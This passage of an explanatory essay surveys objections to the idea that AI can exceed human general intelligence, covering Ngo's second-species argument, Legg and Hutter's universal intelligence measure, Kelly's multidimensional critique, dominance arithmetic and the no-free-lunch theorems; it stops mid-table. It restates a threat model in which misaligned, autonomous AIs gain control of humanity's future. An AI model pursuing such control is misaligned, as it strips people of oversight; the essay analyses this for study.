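# Objections to the idea that AI can exceed humans in general intelligence

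## What the objections deny, and the risk argument they target

The objections dispute the claim that artificial intelligence (AI) systems could become much better than people at cognitive work in general, including science, engineering, planning, persuasion and learning new jobs. A system that is much better than humans at nearly all the cognitive tasks that matter is usually called a superintelligence. Nobody disputes that computers can outperform people at particular tasks. They have beaten the best human chess players since 1997, and a pocket calculator does arithmetic faster than anyone alive.

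Some critics hold that no machine could ever exceed humans in general intelligence, and a few hold that the phrase "smarter than humans" has no meaning. These critics include prominent AI researchers. Whether they are right matters because several of the best-known arguments that advanced AI could be a catastrophe for humanity assume that machines will outthink us.

### The second-species argument

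Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, set out one of the more careful versions of the risk argument in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020). (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that performs comparably to humans on a wide range of tasks.) Ngo argues that humans control the world more than any other species does because our intelligence lets us coordinate complex societies and use advanced technology. If AIs become better than us at the tasks by which we keep that control, and do not want to obey us, humanity could end up as the second most powerful "species" on Earth. Ngo calls this the second-species argument, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell calls the same worry the gorilla problem.

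Ngo claims that, without a concerted effort to prevent it, there is a significant chance that four things come true:

1. People will build AIs that are much more intelligent than humans.
2. Those AIs will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals.
3. Their goals will conflict with ours, in that they will aim at outcomes we do not want.
4. The development of such AIs would lead to their gaining control of humanity's future.

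At the end of *AGI safety from first principles*, Richard Ngo explains that "more intelligent" AIs would be "much better than humans at using generalisable cognitive skills to understand the world". Generalisable skills carry over to tasks the system never trained on. In a 2022 interview with Daniel Filan, *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, he described three ways of looking at this: coping with a wide range of environments, picking up a new task from a couple of demonstrations, and acting coherently over days or months. He thinks they belong together because a system with one narrow job can rely on memorised rules of thumb, while variety, scarce data and long time horizons all require a system that can "get more out of less".

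The word "much" also matters. Ngo counts an AI as superintelligent only if it could do better than all of humanity could by coordinating globally without help from other advanced AI. A machine that slightly outperforms a bright professional would fall far short of that.

Of the four premises, Ngo is most confident that people will build superintelligent AIs. Taking each premise as conditional on the ones before it, he is next most confident that misaligned AIs would gain control, then that the AIs' goals would be misaligned, and least confident that the AIs would be agents with large-scale goals. Anyone who denies that AI can exceed humans in general intelligence is therefore disputing the premise Ngo is most confident in, though he says there is room for reasonable disagreement about all of the argument.

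### General intelligence and universal intelligence

General intelligence, in the sense this argument uses, is the ability to do well on a broad range of cognitive tasks, including new ones. It comes in degrees and doesn't require success at every task. A person who can keep accounts, learn Portuguese and find her way around an unfamiliar city has a lot of it, and a chess program has hardly any.

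Ngo meant his wording as a plainer version of an older definition. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) collected what psychologists had written about intelligence and summarized it as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In their technical sense, the environment includes the goal, which reaches the agent as a reward signal, and the agent's body, so stronger arms do not make an agent more intelligent.

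Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter then made "a wide range" about as wide as it can go. Their formal measure takes in every environment whose behaviour a computer program could describe, provided the total reward on offer never exceeds 1. An agent's score is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, and the sum over all environments μ is its universal intelligence. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in μ. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so one that takes ten more bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much. Simple environments dominate the sum, but every computable environment has some weight.

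The measure ranks agents in ways that ordinary talk about intelligence might not. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, does very badly because it excels in only one complex environment, which has a small weight, and is useless everywhere else. Legg and Hutter show that a crude learner, which only keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards so far, outranks it. A theoretical agent called AIXI gets the highest possible score, but no computer can run it, since choosing its actions requires values of K that no program can compute. Legg and Hutter did not know how people would score. They noted that much of the human brain handles signals from human sense organs and is thus "quite specialised", and wondered whether some machine learning algorithms might score about as well.

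It is therefore consistent to say that humans have a great deal of general intelligence but an unimpressive amount of universal intelligence. People who use one word for both end up talking past each other, as Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis did in public in December 2025 (The Decoder, 2025, *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*). LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, had argued on a podcast that human intelligence is highly specialised and that our sense of being general is an illusion. Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, answered that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". He granted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but held that brains are extremely general because an architecture like the brain's could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data.

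LeCun and his co-authors responded to the charge two months later in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They deny confusing the two kinds of intelligence, because they say humans have neither. Even if the brain approximates a universal computer, they argue, a real person has finite memory, time and attention and can handle only a sliver of all possible problems. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, who is widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever but is bad at chess compared with programs that are not particularly hard to write.

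The critics have the stronger argument on the narrow point that human intelligence is not fully general. Hassabis defended human generality by appealing to time and memory that no brain has, which moved his "general" most of the way towards "universal". But accepting this does not weaken the risk argument, because Ngo's premise compares machines with humans, however general humans are. If humans specialise in a modest range of tasks, a machine only has to beat them over that range. The Carlsen example also counts against a ceiling at human level, since it shows how far a machine can surpass him at chess.

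These critics do not conclude that AI will remain less capable than humans. Goldfeder and colleagues want the field to stop aiming at AGI and aim instead at what they call superhuman adaptable intelligence, which could learn to exceed humans at anything important we do and could also handle tasks we cannot. In a conversation published as LeCun and Manyika (2026) in *Learning Abstractions*, LeCun says he has no doubt that machines will one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains. He objects there to the term, saying "it's the word general that I just don't agree with". His claim that "there is no such thing as general intelligence" is therefore not a prediction that machines will stay below us.

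### Three grounds for objecting

Critics who doubt that AI can surpass us in general argue from three different grounds.

- **Intelligence is not one quantity.** Kevin Kelly (2017), in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, argues that intelligence has many dimensions, so there is no single ladder on which a machine could stand a rung above us. Kelly is a technology writer and a founding editor of *Wired*.
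- **Generality is impossible.** LeCun holds that the no-free-lunch theorems, a set of mathematical results about learning and search methods, rule out any completely general intelligence.
- **Data and environment limit ability.** The AI researcher François Chollet wrote in a 2017 essay, whose summary Florent Crivello, in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, quotes, that our environment and not our brain is currently the bottleneck on our intelligence.

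### How much an objection claims

Critics can start from the same premises and reach conclusions of very different strength. There are four such conclusions, and Kelly's essay contains a version of each.

The most sweeping objection is that "superhuman general intelligence" is meaningless. Kelly calls "smarter than humans" a "meaningless concept", and if he is right, the question of whether AI will surpass us has no answer. An opponent could meet this objection without evidence about AI by defining the phrase so that people can check whether a given machine qualifies.

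Another conclusion is that the phrase makes sense but describes something that cannot exist. This is a claim about all possible machines, so it needs something like a theorem, or at least a trade-off that no design can escape. Kelly offers the engineer's rule that a device that does everything cannot outperform specialised ones. LeCun's stated target is a system that can "solve every problem in the world", but a machine could fail to solve an enormous number of problems and still outperform every human at every job humans do.

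A more modest critic accepts that AI may surpass humans but expects it to stop improving soon afterwards. Kelly asks why humans could not already be at or near the maximum. Assessing this objection requires asking, task by task, how far performance can exceed the best human's. If the ceiling were only slightly above the best individual humans, machines could still be very good but could not meet Ngo's bar.

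The last conclusion is that machines may become far more intelligent than us, but that this would not give them much power. Kelly coined the word "thinkism" for the belief that only a shortage of thinking holds progress back. He argues that no amount of thought will reveal how cells age without experiments. Chollet similarly complained that his opponents treat intelligence as "a kind of superpower". Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superintelligence would be dangerous, responded in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) that a superpower is a good description of what a human has from a chimpanzee's perspective. His response rests on one case, the gap between two species of ape, and does not settle whether a further increase in intelligence would bring a similar gain in power.

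These conclusions can conflict. Someone who says that "smarter" is meaningless cannot easily add that the limit of smartness is close, since closeness needs a scale. Kelly avoids this problem by putting a separate limit on each dimension of thinking. That is coherent, but he then needs to argue for each dimension that the limit lies near human ability. Kelly also claims that cost will constrain attempts to reproduce human thinking in other materials. This matters little to the dispute, because a machine need not think like a person to outperform one, and Kelly himself expects AI to think differently from us.

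An objection threatens a risk argument only if it would, if true, make something the argument depends on false or much less likely. It may be true that no system can solve every computable problem, but that wouldn't undermine any of Ngo's four premises, because none of them requires a system that can. A low ceiling on ability would undermine the premise about superintelligence. If intelligence gives little power, that would instead undermine the premise about gaining control. Some disagreements with the risk argument are about goals and control, not ability. On the podcast, LeCun said that being intelligent and wanting to dominate are two different things, and he told Manyika that even when AI systems are better than us at research "we will still be their boss". He can hold both views while expecting machines to overtake us.

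### How common the denial is

Surveys of experts give only a rough idea of how many people hold any of these objections, because the questions are mostly about when machines will outperform humans and seldom about whether they will. In late 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, whose combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. They would probably not have given that forecast if most of them thought such machines impossible. But they gave a 50% chance of every occupation being fully automated only by 2116, so the dates depend heavily on how the question is worded. Neither question covered how far machines would surpass humans or how much power that would give them, so a researcher could give an early date and still hold either of the two milder objections.

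## Whether "smarter than humans" means anything if intelligence has many dimensions

Kelly reaches his most sweeping claim, that "smarter than humans" has no meaning, in several steps, and most of them are sound.

### Kelly's argument against the ladder

Kelly (2017) thinks most technical people picture intelligence as something like the loudness of a sound. A small animal is quiet, a genius is loud, and it is easy to imagine a volume beyond any human's. He compares this to the old idea of evolution as a ladder with humans near the top. He argues that a cockroach is as highly evolved as a person, because every species alive today has about three billion years of successful reproduction behind it.

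He then proposes a test. If intelligence were a single quantity, we should be able to rank eight animals by intelligence, including a squirrel, an octopus, a parrot and a gorilla. Nobody has evidence for any such ranking. Zoologists find that animals think in very different ways, and they use a different measure for each. A squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which no human could do, but by our standards it is unintelligent in other ways.

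Kelly therefore treats intelligence as a space with many dimensions rather than a single line. Deduction, spatial reasoning, emotional intelligence and long-term memory each vary along their own continuum, and every mind, whether a human or a search engine, is a particular combination of them. Machines will exceed us in many dimensions, he says, but "no one entity will do all we do better". He compares this to physical machines, which as a class beat any person at running, lifting and cutting, though no single machine beats an average person at everything that person does. On his blog, The Technium, he adds that we cannot say whether a cucumber is more complex than a Boeing 747, and he expects it to be just as hard to declare one mind smarter than another.

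The comparison with evolution adds little, because "equally evolved" means only that two lineages are equally old, and equally old lineages can produce a fast animal and a slow one. The line-up of animals is better evidence, but it shows only that no single order covers all eight. We may still be able to rank some pairs of minds. A person's size also has several dimensions, and there may be no right answer about whether a tall thin man is bigger than a short fat one, but someone both taller and heavier than you is bigger than you.

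Kelly's prediction that no one entity will do everything better than humans is also a problem for his argument. The prediction is meaningful, and a machine that did everything better than humans would have an obvious claim to be smarter than them. He closes the essay by admitting that he could be wrong and that somebody might yet discover a universal metric for intelligence.

### The pluralist view that minds cannot be compared

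Kelly still allows us to compare minds one dimension at a time, but some people deny even that. In *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025) describe two views that they think AI researchers hold, often without noticing.

Intelligence realists believe that a single universal process makes any system intelligent, that science can discover it, and that we can rank systems by how closely they approximate it. Legg and Hutter's measure of universal intelligence is a clear example of this view. It adds up a system's success across environments, which, as Oldenburg and colleagues point out, makes sense only if success in one environment can be weighed against success in another.

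Intelligence pluralists hold that intelligence consists of many different processes, that we can understand each only in the setting where it developed, and that there is no common standard by which to rank them. A favourite example is the desert ant, which finds its way home by keeping track of how far and in which direction it has walked. This method works very well in a featureless desert but would be disastrous in a forest, where using landmarks works better.

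A realist replies that ants and humans solve the same problem, planning a path under uncertainty, by different means. Pluralists answer that an outside observer imposes the description "path planning" on the ant. They think ants and humans face different problems because they are different agents in different environments. A fair comparison would have to treat each agent and its environment as a unit, but each unit is unique and so could only be compared with itself. Oldenburg and colleagues say that one sign of a pluralist is rejecting comparisons between systems as a "category error". They also describe people in between, who will say only that one system is more intelligent than another at a given task. Oldenburg and colleagues don't try to settle who is right.

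Pluralism has a drawback, which they acknowledge. If intelligence is whatever cognitive strategy lets a creature get by in its niche, then every species that has survived is intelligent, and calling a species intelligent no longer distinguishes it from the others. They suggest pluralists would find other properties more useful, such as how dangerous an agent is to other agents, how efficient it is, and how innovative it is compared with others. These properties are relational, meaning they hold only among a specific set of agents.

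Someone worried about advanced AI could stop using the word "intelligence" and ask instead how dangerous a given machine is to humans. Pluralists, who hold that intelligence has many dimensions, allow that question.

### Strange intelligence

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), Chilson and Schwitzgebel, philosophers at the University of California, Riverside, take a middle position. They reject what they call the linear model, on which every intelligent being has at least a rough place on one scale. People who predict an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI systems and ability grows very fast, often rely on that model. A graph of intelligence rising exponentially over time needs some quantity on its vertical axis.

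Chilson and Schwitzgebel think general intelligence is not a single quantity. You could try to measure it by listing every kind of cognitive task, weighting each one, testing a system on all of them, and combining the results into one score, perhaps with a rule that gross incompetence at something important lowers the total. This Model X might give the system an intelligence of 3.56, but they argue that there will always be a Model Y that is about as plausible and gives a very different result. Whether to include vision, for example, is a hard choice. Picking out the shapes of objects in a cluttered room takes very complex processing, but it is not clear that it belongs in the same construct as solving word puzzles. Leaving it out, though, would omit a large part of most people's thinking.

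They still keep the concept of general intelligence. Their definition is close to Legg and Hutter's, but they say that the ability varies along a huge number of dimensions. They expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", superhuman in some areas, subhuman in others, and prone to errors that few people would make. An AI's strangeness is separate from its ability. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), a paper on alien minds and language models, notes that definitions like Legg and Hutter's let us compare a radically non-human AI with humans on reasoning, planning or learning.

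If intelligence has many dimensions, an odd mistake is weaker evidence against an AI's general intelligence than critics sometimes think. An image classifier might mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle, but optical illusions fool people too, and nobody concludes that people lack general intelligence. Likewise, a high score on an IQ test doesn't show that a machine can do much else.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel do accept one overall comparison, that chess programs and self-driving cars are narrower than humans "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". Such comparisons therefore don't need a single correct metric when nearly all the sensible ones agree. They also doubt that any AI will outperform us at virtually every intellectual task, because its architecture will differ from ours. They may be right, but this is a prediction about machines and doesn't follow from intelligence having many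 dimensions.

### Being better at everything

*Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a 2017 post on the blog of Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), responds directly to Kelly. It leaves open whether intelligence has one dimension or several, and argues that "smarter than humans" has a meaning either way. Its example is playing center field in baseball, which takes several skills, including running, throwing, telling balls from strikes, and hitting with accuracy and with power. Every major league center fielder is far better than the writer at every one of these skills, and so is vastly better at the position, however much throwing matters compared with hitting.

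Some made-up numbers show how far this answer goes. Suppose there are five abilities and humans score 100 on each.

| | Ability 1 | Ability 2 | Ability 3 | Ability 4 | Ability 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| System A | 120 | 130 | 110 | 105 | 140 |
| System B | 300 | 250 | 200 | 150 | 40 |

An overall score can be calculated as a weighted average of the scores for each ability, with every weight positive. Whatever the weights are, humans get 100 and System A gets between 105 and 140. People who disagree about how much each ability matters will therefore still agree that A ranks above humans.

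One system dominates another if it is at least as good on every ability considered and better on at least one. A system ranks higher under every positive weighting of the abilities if, and only if, it dominates the other. Whatever the weights, each ability adds at least as much to the dominant system's total as to the other's, and at least one adds more. If a system does not dominate and the two are not exactly level, the other is ahead on some ability, and putting enough weight on that ability ranks the other higher.

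If intelligence has many dimensions, minds can only be partially ranked. Some pairs have a definite order, but in others neither mind is above or level with the other.

The older definitions of superhuman AI don't mention a single scale of intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote I. J. Good, a colleague of Alan Turing, who in 1965 made a claim of dominance when he described a machine that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". They also quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 definition requires an intellect that greatly exceeds humans in "virtually all domains of interest". Bostrom allows a few exceptions and ignores abilities nobody cares about.

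Kelly could fairly reply that dominance becomes rarer as the list of abilities grows. If the abilities were unrelated and two minds were equally likely to be ahead on each one, the chance that either mind would be ahead on all of them would be 1 in 16 for five abilities and about 1 in 500,000 for twenty. But abilities tend to go together in people, which makes dominance more likely. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounts how Sarah Constantin reminded the psychologist Steven Pinker that he himself defends g, the statistical factor that accounts for much of the variation in human test scores. She asked whether it was so unreasonable to suppose that g would still mean something beyond the human range.

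### Being better at most things

System B is the harder case and probably the more realistic one. It is far above humans on four abilities and far below them on the fifth, so it does not dominate them. If all five abilities count equally, B scores 188 and humans score 100, but a large enough weight on the fifth ability puts humans ahead.

How much would that person have to care? Suppose the first four abilities share their part of the weight equally. B averages 225 on them, and if the fifth ability carries a fraction w of the total weight, B's score is

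225 × (1 − w) + 40 × w

This is above 100 as long as w is less than 125/185, so B ranks higher unless the fifth ability has more than about 68% of the weight. In general, if a system is behind by D on one ability and ahead by L on average across the others, the ranking reverses only when the weak ability has more than L/(L + D) of the weight.

The weight the fifth ability needs for humans to match B overall depends on how the other four share the rest. It needs about 45% if the rest all goes to the fourth, where B's lead is smallest, and about 77% if it all goes to the first. So anyone who gives the fifth ability less than 45% must rank B above humans, however they weight the other four.

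Whether 45% or 68% is absurd depends on the fifth ability. Nobody would give half the total to remembering where the acorns are, but half might be reasonable for noticing that a plan has gone wrong.

A weighted sum can also be the wrong way to combine abilities, because it lets a very high score on one ability make up for a very low score on another, which some jobs don't allow. A surgeon with perfect judgement and badly shaking hands is a bad surgeon. If we scored each system by its weakest ability alone, B would get 40 and rank below humans, while A would get 105 and still rank above them. A system that is at least as good as another on every ability cannot score lower under any rule that never penalises doing better.

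Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares rely on a lopsided comparison of this kind. On the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say that intelligence is not a simple scalar, a quantity that a single number can express. They say they agree with the underlying critique, for which they cite the computer scientist Ernest Davis. They also grant that more computing power may not always produce a smarter AI and that greater intelligence may not always bring greater power. But they argue that humans outclass chimpanzees by a wide margin even though animal intelligence isn't a scalar either, and that something could outclass humans in the same way.

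This is a good answer to Kelly, and his own squirrel example supports it. Humans are not better than squirrels on every dimension, because squirrels are better at remembering where acorns are, yet hardly anyone finds it meaningless to say that a person is smarter than a squirrel. Only a very odd set of weights would reverse the order. The chimpanzee comparison shows that a large gap is possible between minds with many dimensions, though Yudkowsky and Soares say only that another such gap could open up above us.

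The writer at Princeton CITP expects that if machine intelligence stays multi-dimensional, machines will overtake humans gradually, in one dimension after another. There may then be no particular day when they become smarter than humans. Judgements about which is smarter would also change gradually, as fewer and fewer reasonable weightings of the dimensions favoured humans.

### What becomes of an IQ of 10,000

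Kelly's objection does defeat claims that measure AI's intelligence with a single number. Fortune (2017) reported that Masayoshi Son, the head of the Japanese technology investor SoftBank, predicted that a computer brain would have an IQ of 10,000 within 30 years, compared with 100 for the average human. Fortune (2024) later reported that he was predicting artificial superintelligence 10,000 times smarter than the most intelligent person.

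Neither an IQ of 10,000 nor the phrase "10,000 times smarter" means anything. An IQ score shows where someone stands among other people. Test designers set the average at 100 and usually set the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread, at 15. On that scale, the top scorer among eight billion people would be at roughly 195. A score of 10,000 would be 660 standard deviations above the average, and no population could be large enough to include it. The phrase "10,000 times smarter" has a further problem. IQ has no true zero, so a person with an IQ of 140 is not twice as smart as a person with an IQ of 70.

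According to a reader's 2020 summary of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, he imagined an AI with an IQ of 6,455 and warned that it might be only a set of special-purpose algorithms for answering intelligence-test questions. We could infer very little from its score about what else the machine could do.

People who worry about AI can give up these numbers without seriously weakening their case. Ngo's argument, for instance, requires that AIs be better than us at the tasks by which we keep control of the world, but not that we can say how much smarter they are.

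### Who chooses the abilities

Critics have a point that defenders of the phrase "smarter than humans" still have to say which abilities count. A commenter on the Princeton CITP post observed that we know the component skills of playing center field and can measure them fairly objectively, and asked whether the same is true of intelligence, which it is not. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that grasping things with five fingers requires intelligence. If that ability counts, a program with no hands cannot match or beat anyone on every ability.

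Whether a system is smarter than humans also depends on which humans we compare it with. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* notes that people can argue about this as well as about which tasks count. System A beats the humans in the table on every ability, but it scores only 105 on the fourth, so it would not dominate an unusual person who scores 106 there. If the right comparison is all of humanity working together, and such a team would score 150 on each ability, A is worse than the team at everything. Ngo uses that much harder comparison as his standard for superintelligence.

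"Smarter than humans" is incomplete until we know which abilities count and how they are weighted, just as "a better athlete" is incomplete until we know the events. A decathlon combines the results of ten events using a points table, and a different table would sometimes produce a different winner. Somebody who wins all ten events wins under any sensible table, and somebody who wins nine by a wide margin and comes last in the other wins under most of them.

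The purpose of the question usually narrows down which abilities to compare. An employer deciding whether to replace an accountant with AI cares about accounting. Somebody asking whether machines could take control from us cares about abilities such as strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons research, and can leave out echolocation. People will still disagree about borderline abilities, but the more lopsided the comparison is, the less that disagreement matters.

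### Abilities that share no scale

A pluralist can object to the arithmetic about System B. Adding 300 on one ability to 40 on another assumes that a point on each is worth the same, and for most pairs of abilities nobody knows whether that is true.

The objection is correct, and it affects the threshold. Suppose we record each score as the number of doublings above the human level, so that 200 becomes 1, 50 becomes −1 and humans score 0 on everything. B's performance is the same, but its first four scores now average about 1.12 and its fifth is about −1.32. The fifth ability now needs only about 46% of the weight for humans to come out ahead, down from 68%. Neither way of recording the scores is the right one, so we should treat a precise threshold like 68% as an illustration and distrust anyone who claims to have measured one for a real system.

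None of this affects System A, which is better than humans at every ability on either scale. To establish dominance, we only need to know who is better at each ability, so we never have to weigh one ability against another.

A strict pluralist goes further and denies that humans and machines share any ability on which they could be compared. Oldenburg and colleagues describe pluralists who doubt that a language model is doing arithmetic at all when it prints correct sums, since it may be doing something quite different that produces the same answers. But anyone who wants to know what 17 times 23 is will be satisfied with 391, however the model arrived at it. Similarly, an ant and a human may not share a problem called path planning, but if both want the same crumb, we can still compare how quickly they reach it.

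Humans and AIs often pursue the same goals. They play the same games, trade in the same markets and write software that either works or doesn't, so we can see who did better without a theory of how either one thinks. The argument that intelligence has too many dimensions for an overall ranking is strongest for minds in separate niches, like those of an ant and an octopus, and weakens the more directly a machine competes with us.

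People disagree about what it means to comfort a grieving friend well or to judge wisely whether a war is just. Until they agree, nobody can say whether a machine is better or worse than humans at these things. Someone who claims that an AI is smarter than humans can leave these abilities out of the comparison, provided that they say so and that their argument does not depend on them.

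## What the no-free-lunch theorems prove

Even if intelligence has many dimensions, a machine could still be better than us on all the ones that matter. Some critics think the no-free-lunch theorems rule this out. These theorems, from the 1990s, show that all methods of learning or searching do equally well on average across every possible problem. The name reflects the idea that a method that does better than average on some problems must do worse on others.

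### The theorems for learning and for search

David Wolpert proved the version for learning in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (1996). A learning algorithm here is any rule that takes a set of examples, such as photographs labelled "cat" or "not cat", and guesses the answers for other cases. The target function is the full list of right answers for all possible cases. Wolpert compared algorithms by their mistakes on cases missing from the examples, and showed that for any two algorithms A and B, there are "as many" target functions on which A makes fewer mistakes than B as the other way round. He put "as many" in quotation marks because the count is loose and a big win counts for more than a small one.

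An example from Wolpert shows how odd this result is. Scientists often choose between learning methods by cross-validation, which means testing each method on held-back data and keeping the one that does best. A scientist who ran the same tests but always kept the worst method would do just as well, averaged over all possible target functions.

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved a similar result for search. The task is like looking for the highest point in a landscape without a map, by measuring the height at one spot after another. An algorithm decides where to measure next on the basis of the heights found so far. For any two algorithms A and B,

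Σ E(Φ | f, m, A) = Σ E(Φ | f, m, B)

The sum is over every possible problem f, m is the number of different spots measured, and Φ is any score that depends only on the heights found. E(Φ | f, m, A) is the expected score of algorithm A on problem f after m measurements. So, on average over all problems, always climbing uphill finds high ground no sooner than always walking downhill or picking spots at random.

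Giving every f the same weight in the sum amounts to assuming that every possible problem is equally likely. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, state that the search theorem holds for a finite set of equally likely problems exactly when the set is closed under permutation. This means that shuffling the heights among the spots in any problem in the set always gives a problem that is also in the set. They report that the kinds of problem people face in practice are unlikely to meet this condition. The set of real mountain ranges, for example, does not meet it, because shuffling the altitudes of every square metre of Switzerland would not produce another mountain range.

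### A proof with eight functions

A small example illustrates the idea behind the learning theorem. Suppose an unknown function f gives each of three inputs, 1, 2 and 3, the value 0 or 1. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 such functions. We see f(1) and f(2) and have to guess f(3). One rule, "same again", guesses that f(3) equals f(2). Another, "switch", guesses the opposite.

| f(1), f(2), f(3) | Same again | Switch | Equal odds | Odds favouring constant functions |
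|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | right | wrong | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| 0, 0, 1 | wrong | right | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| 0, 1, 0 | wrong | right | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| 0, 1, 1 | right | wrong | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| 1, 0, 0 | right | wrong | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| 1, 0, 1 | wrong | right | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| 1, 1, 0 | wrong | right | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| 1, 1, 1 | right | wrong | 1/8 | 1/4 |

Suppose we see f(1) = 0 and f(2) = 0. Only the functions in the top two rows fit, and they have different values for f(3). If all eight functions are equally likely, so are these two, and any guess about f(3) is right half the time. The same is true whatever the first two values are, because exactly two functions always fit, one with f(3) = 0 and one with f(3) = 1. A cleverer rule can't do better, because the data are the same whichever of the two is the real one.

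In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) count the possible functions in the general case. With n inputs and k possible outputs, there are kⁿ functions. Once the outputs for m inputs are known, kⁿ⁻ᵐ functions still fit, and exactly 1/k of these give each possible output for any unseen input.

In the last column, only the odds change. The two constant functions (0, 0, 0 and 1, 1, 1) have probability 1/4 each, and the other six have 1/12 each. After two zeros, the function 0, 0, 0 is three times as likely as 0, 0, 1, so the guess f(3) = 0 is right three times in four. Over all eight functions, "same again" is now right two-thirds of the time and "switch" one-third.

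Unequal odds aren't enough by themselves, though. If the functions 0, 0, 1 and 1, 1, 0 had probability 1/4 each and the others 1/12, "switch" would be right two-thirds of the time instead. As Wolpert and Macready pointed out in their original paper, knowing that our problems have some structure does not justify choosing any particular algorithm unless we know what the structure is and choose an algorithm that suits it.

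### How critics use the theorems

François Chollet cited the theorem in a 2017 essay, to which Yudkowsky replied for MIRI. Chollet wrote that there is no such thing as "general" intelligence, and that "we know this for a fact" because no problem-solving algorithm can outperform random chance across all possible problems. He concluded that we can understand intelligence only in relation to a specific problem. In his view, an octopus's intelligence is specialised in being an octopus, and ours in being human.

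Blake Richards, who works on both neuroscience and AI, made a more careful version of the argument in a 2022 interview. He said that the theorem rules out an AI that is good at literally everything, but that "everything" includes some very strange tasks nobody needs done, and that no such proof exists for the tasks we care about. He thought a system somewhat more general than humans might be possible. He still doubted that one system would ever fold proteins, manage traffic and chat about your grandmother's visit, but he based that doubt on how poorly training on one kind of task had carried over to others, not on the theorem.

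Goldfeder and colleagues, who include LeCun, use the theorem to reject definitions of AGI that cover "literally anything computable", among which they count Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence. They argue that no one could build a system that meets such a definition. But Legg and Hutter's formal measure gives simple environments much more weight than complex ones, so the theorem's assumption of equal odds doesn't hold, and agents do get different scores. Building an agent that scores well may still be impractical, but not because of the no-free-lunch theorems.

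They also restate the theorem as the claim that a system spreading a finite amount of energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each. This is a separate argument that limited resources favour specialists, and the theorem doesn't support it. Wolpert and Macready compared algorithms only by the number of different points they test, and said their results didn't cover measures such as running time.

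*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) uses the same reasoning to conclude that "general learning" has no meaning until one specifies which tasks are likely to come up. That is correct, but specifying them is easy, because people who worry about superhuman AI mean tasks that come up in our world.

LeCun and Hassabis were partly arguing about this theorem in their December 2025 exchange over general and universal intelligence. As The Decoder reported, Hassabis acknowledged it when he granted that finite systems have to specialise. LeCun said humans are terrible at chess because we don't have the memory to explore enough possible moves. Hassabis answered that it was remarkable that brains which evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747.

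Goldfeder and colleagues replied that finite humans have neither kind of intelligence, and added that we can represent only an infinitesimal fraction of all possible functions. They are right about the fraction, because a memory of B bits can be in at most 2^B different states and so can distinguish at most 2^B functions. With only 60 yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no output, there are already 2^(2^60) functions, and telling them all apart would take about a billion billion bits of memory. But the same calculation applies to every possible brain and computer, so it gives no reason to think that machines must stop at or below our level.

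### Why the theorems do not protect our lead

Averaged over all possible problems, a person, a chimpanzee and a coin flip do equally well. If this ruled out a machine more intelligent than a person, it would also rule out a person more intelligent than a chimpanzee. But people do better than chimpanzees on the problems that come up on Earth, and people control what happens to chimpanzees' forests.

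In his reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky makes a similar comparison between humans and octopuses. Natural selection never prepared people to walk on the Moon, but they have done it because the Moon resembles the Earth in ways that matter, such as electrons having the same charge every time anyone measures it. In a universe where past measurements did not help predict the next one, humans and everything else would stop functioning.

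Yudkowsky also shows how one predictor can be more general than another even though none is best at everything. Imagine guessing a sequence of coin flips when the coin may not be fair. A very narrow predictor always gives heads a 73% chance. A broader one, Laplace's rule of succession, assumes at the start that the coin could have any bias. After M heads and N tails, it gives the next flip a probability of heads of

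(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

The learner learns the bias of whatever coin it is given. After four heads and no tails, for example, it gives tails a chance of one in six.

We can score a predictor by how many bits it takes to record the flips when outcomes it rates as likely get shorter codes. Lower scores are better, and recording 1,000 flips with no prediction takes 1,000 bits. These are the approximate scores Yudkowsky's two predictors would get on four typical sequences, rounded to the nearest five bits.

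| Source of 1,000 flips | Always 73% heads | Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Coin that lands heads 73% of the time | 840 | 845 |
| Coin that lands heads 7% of the time | 1,790 | 370 |
| Fair coin | 1,170 | 1,005 |
| HTTHTTHTT… repeating | 1,410 | 925 |

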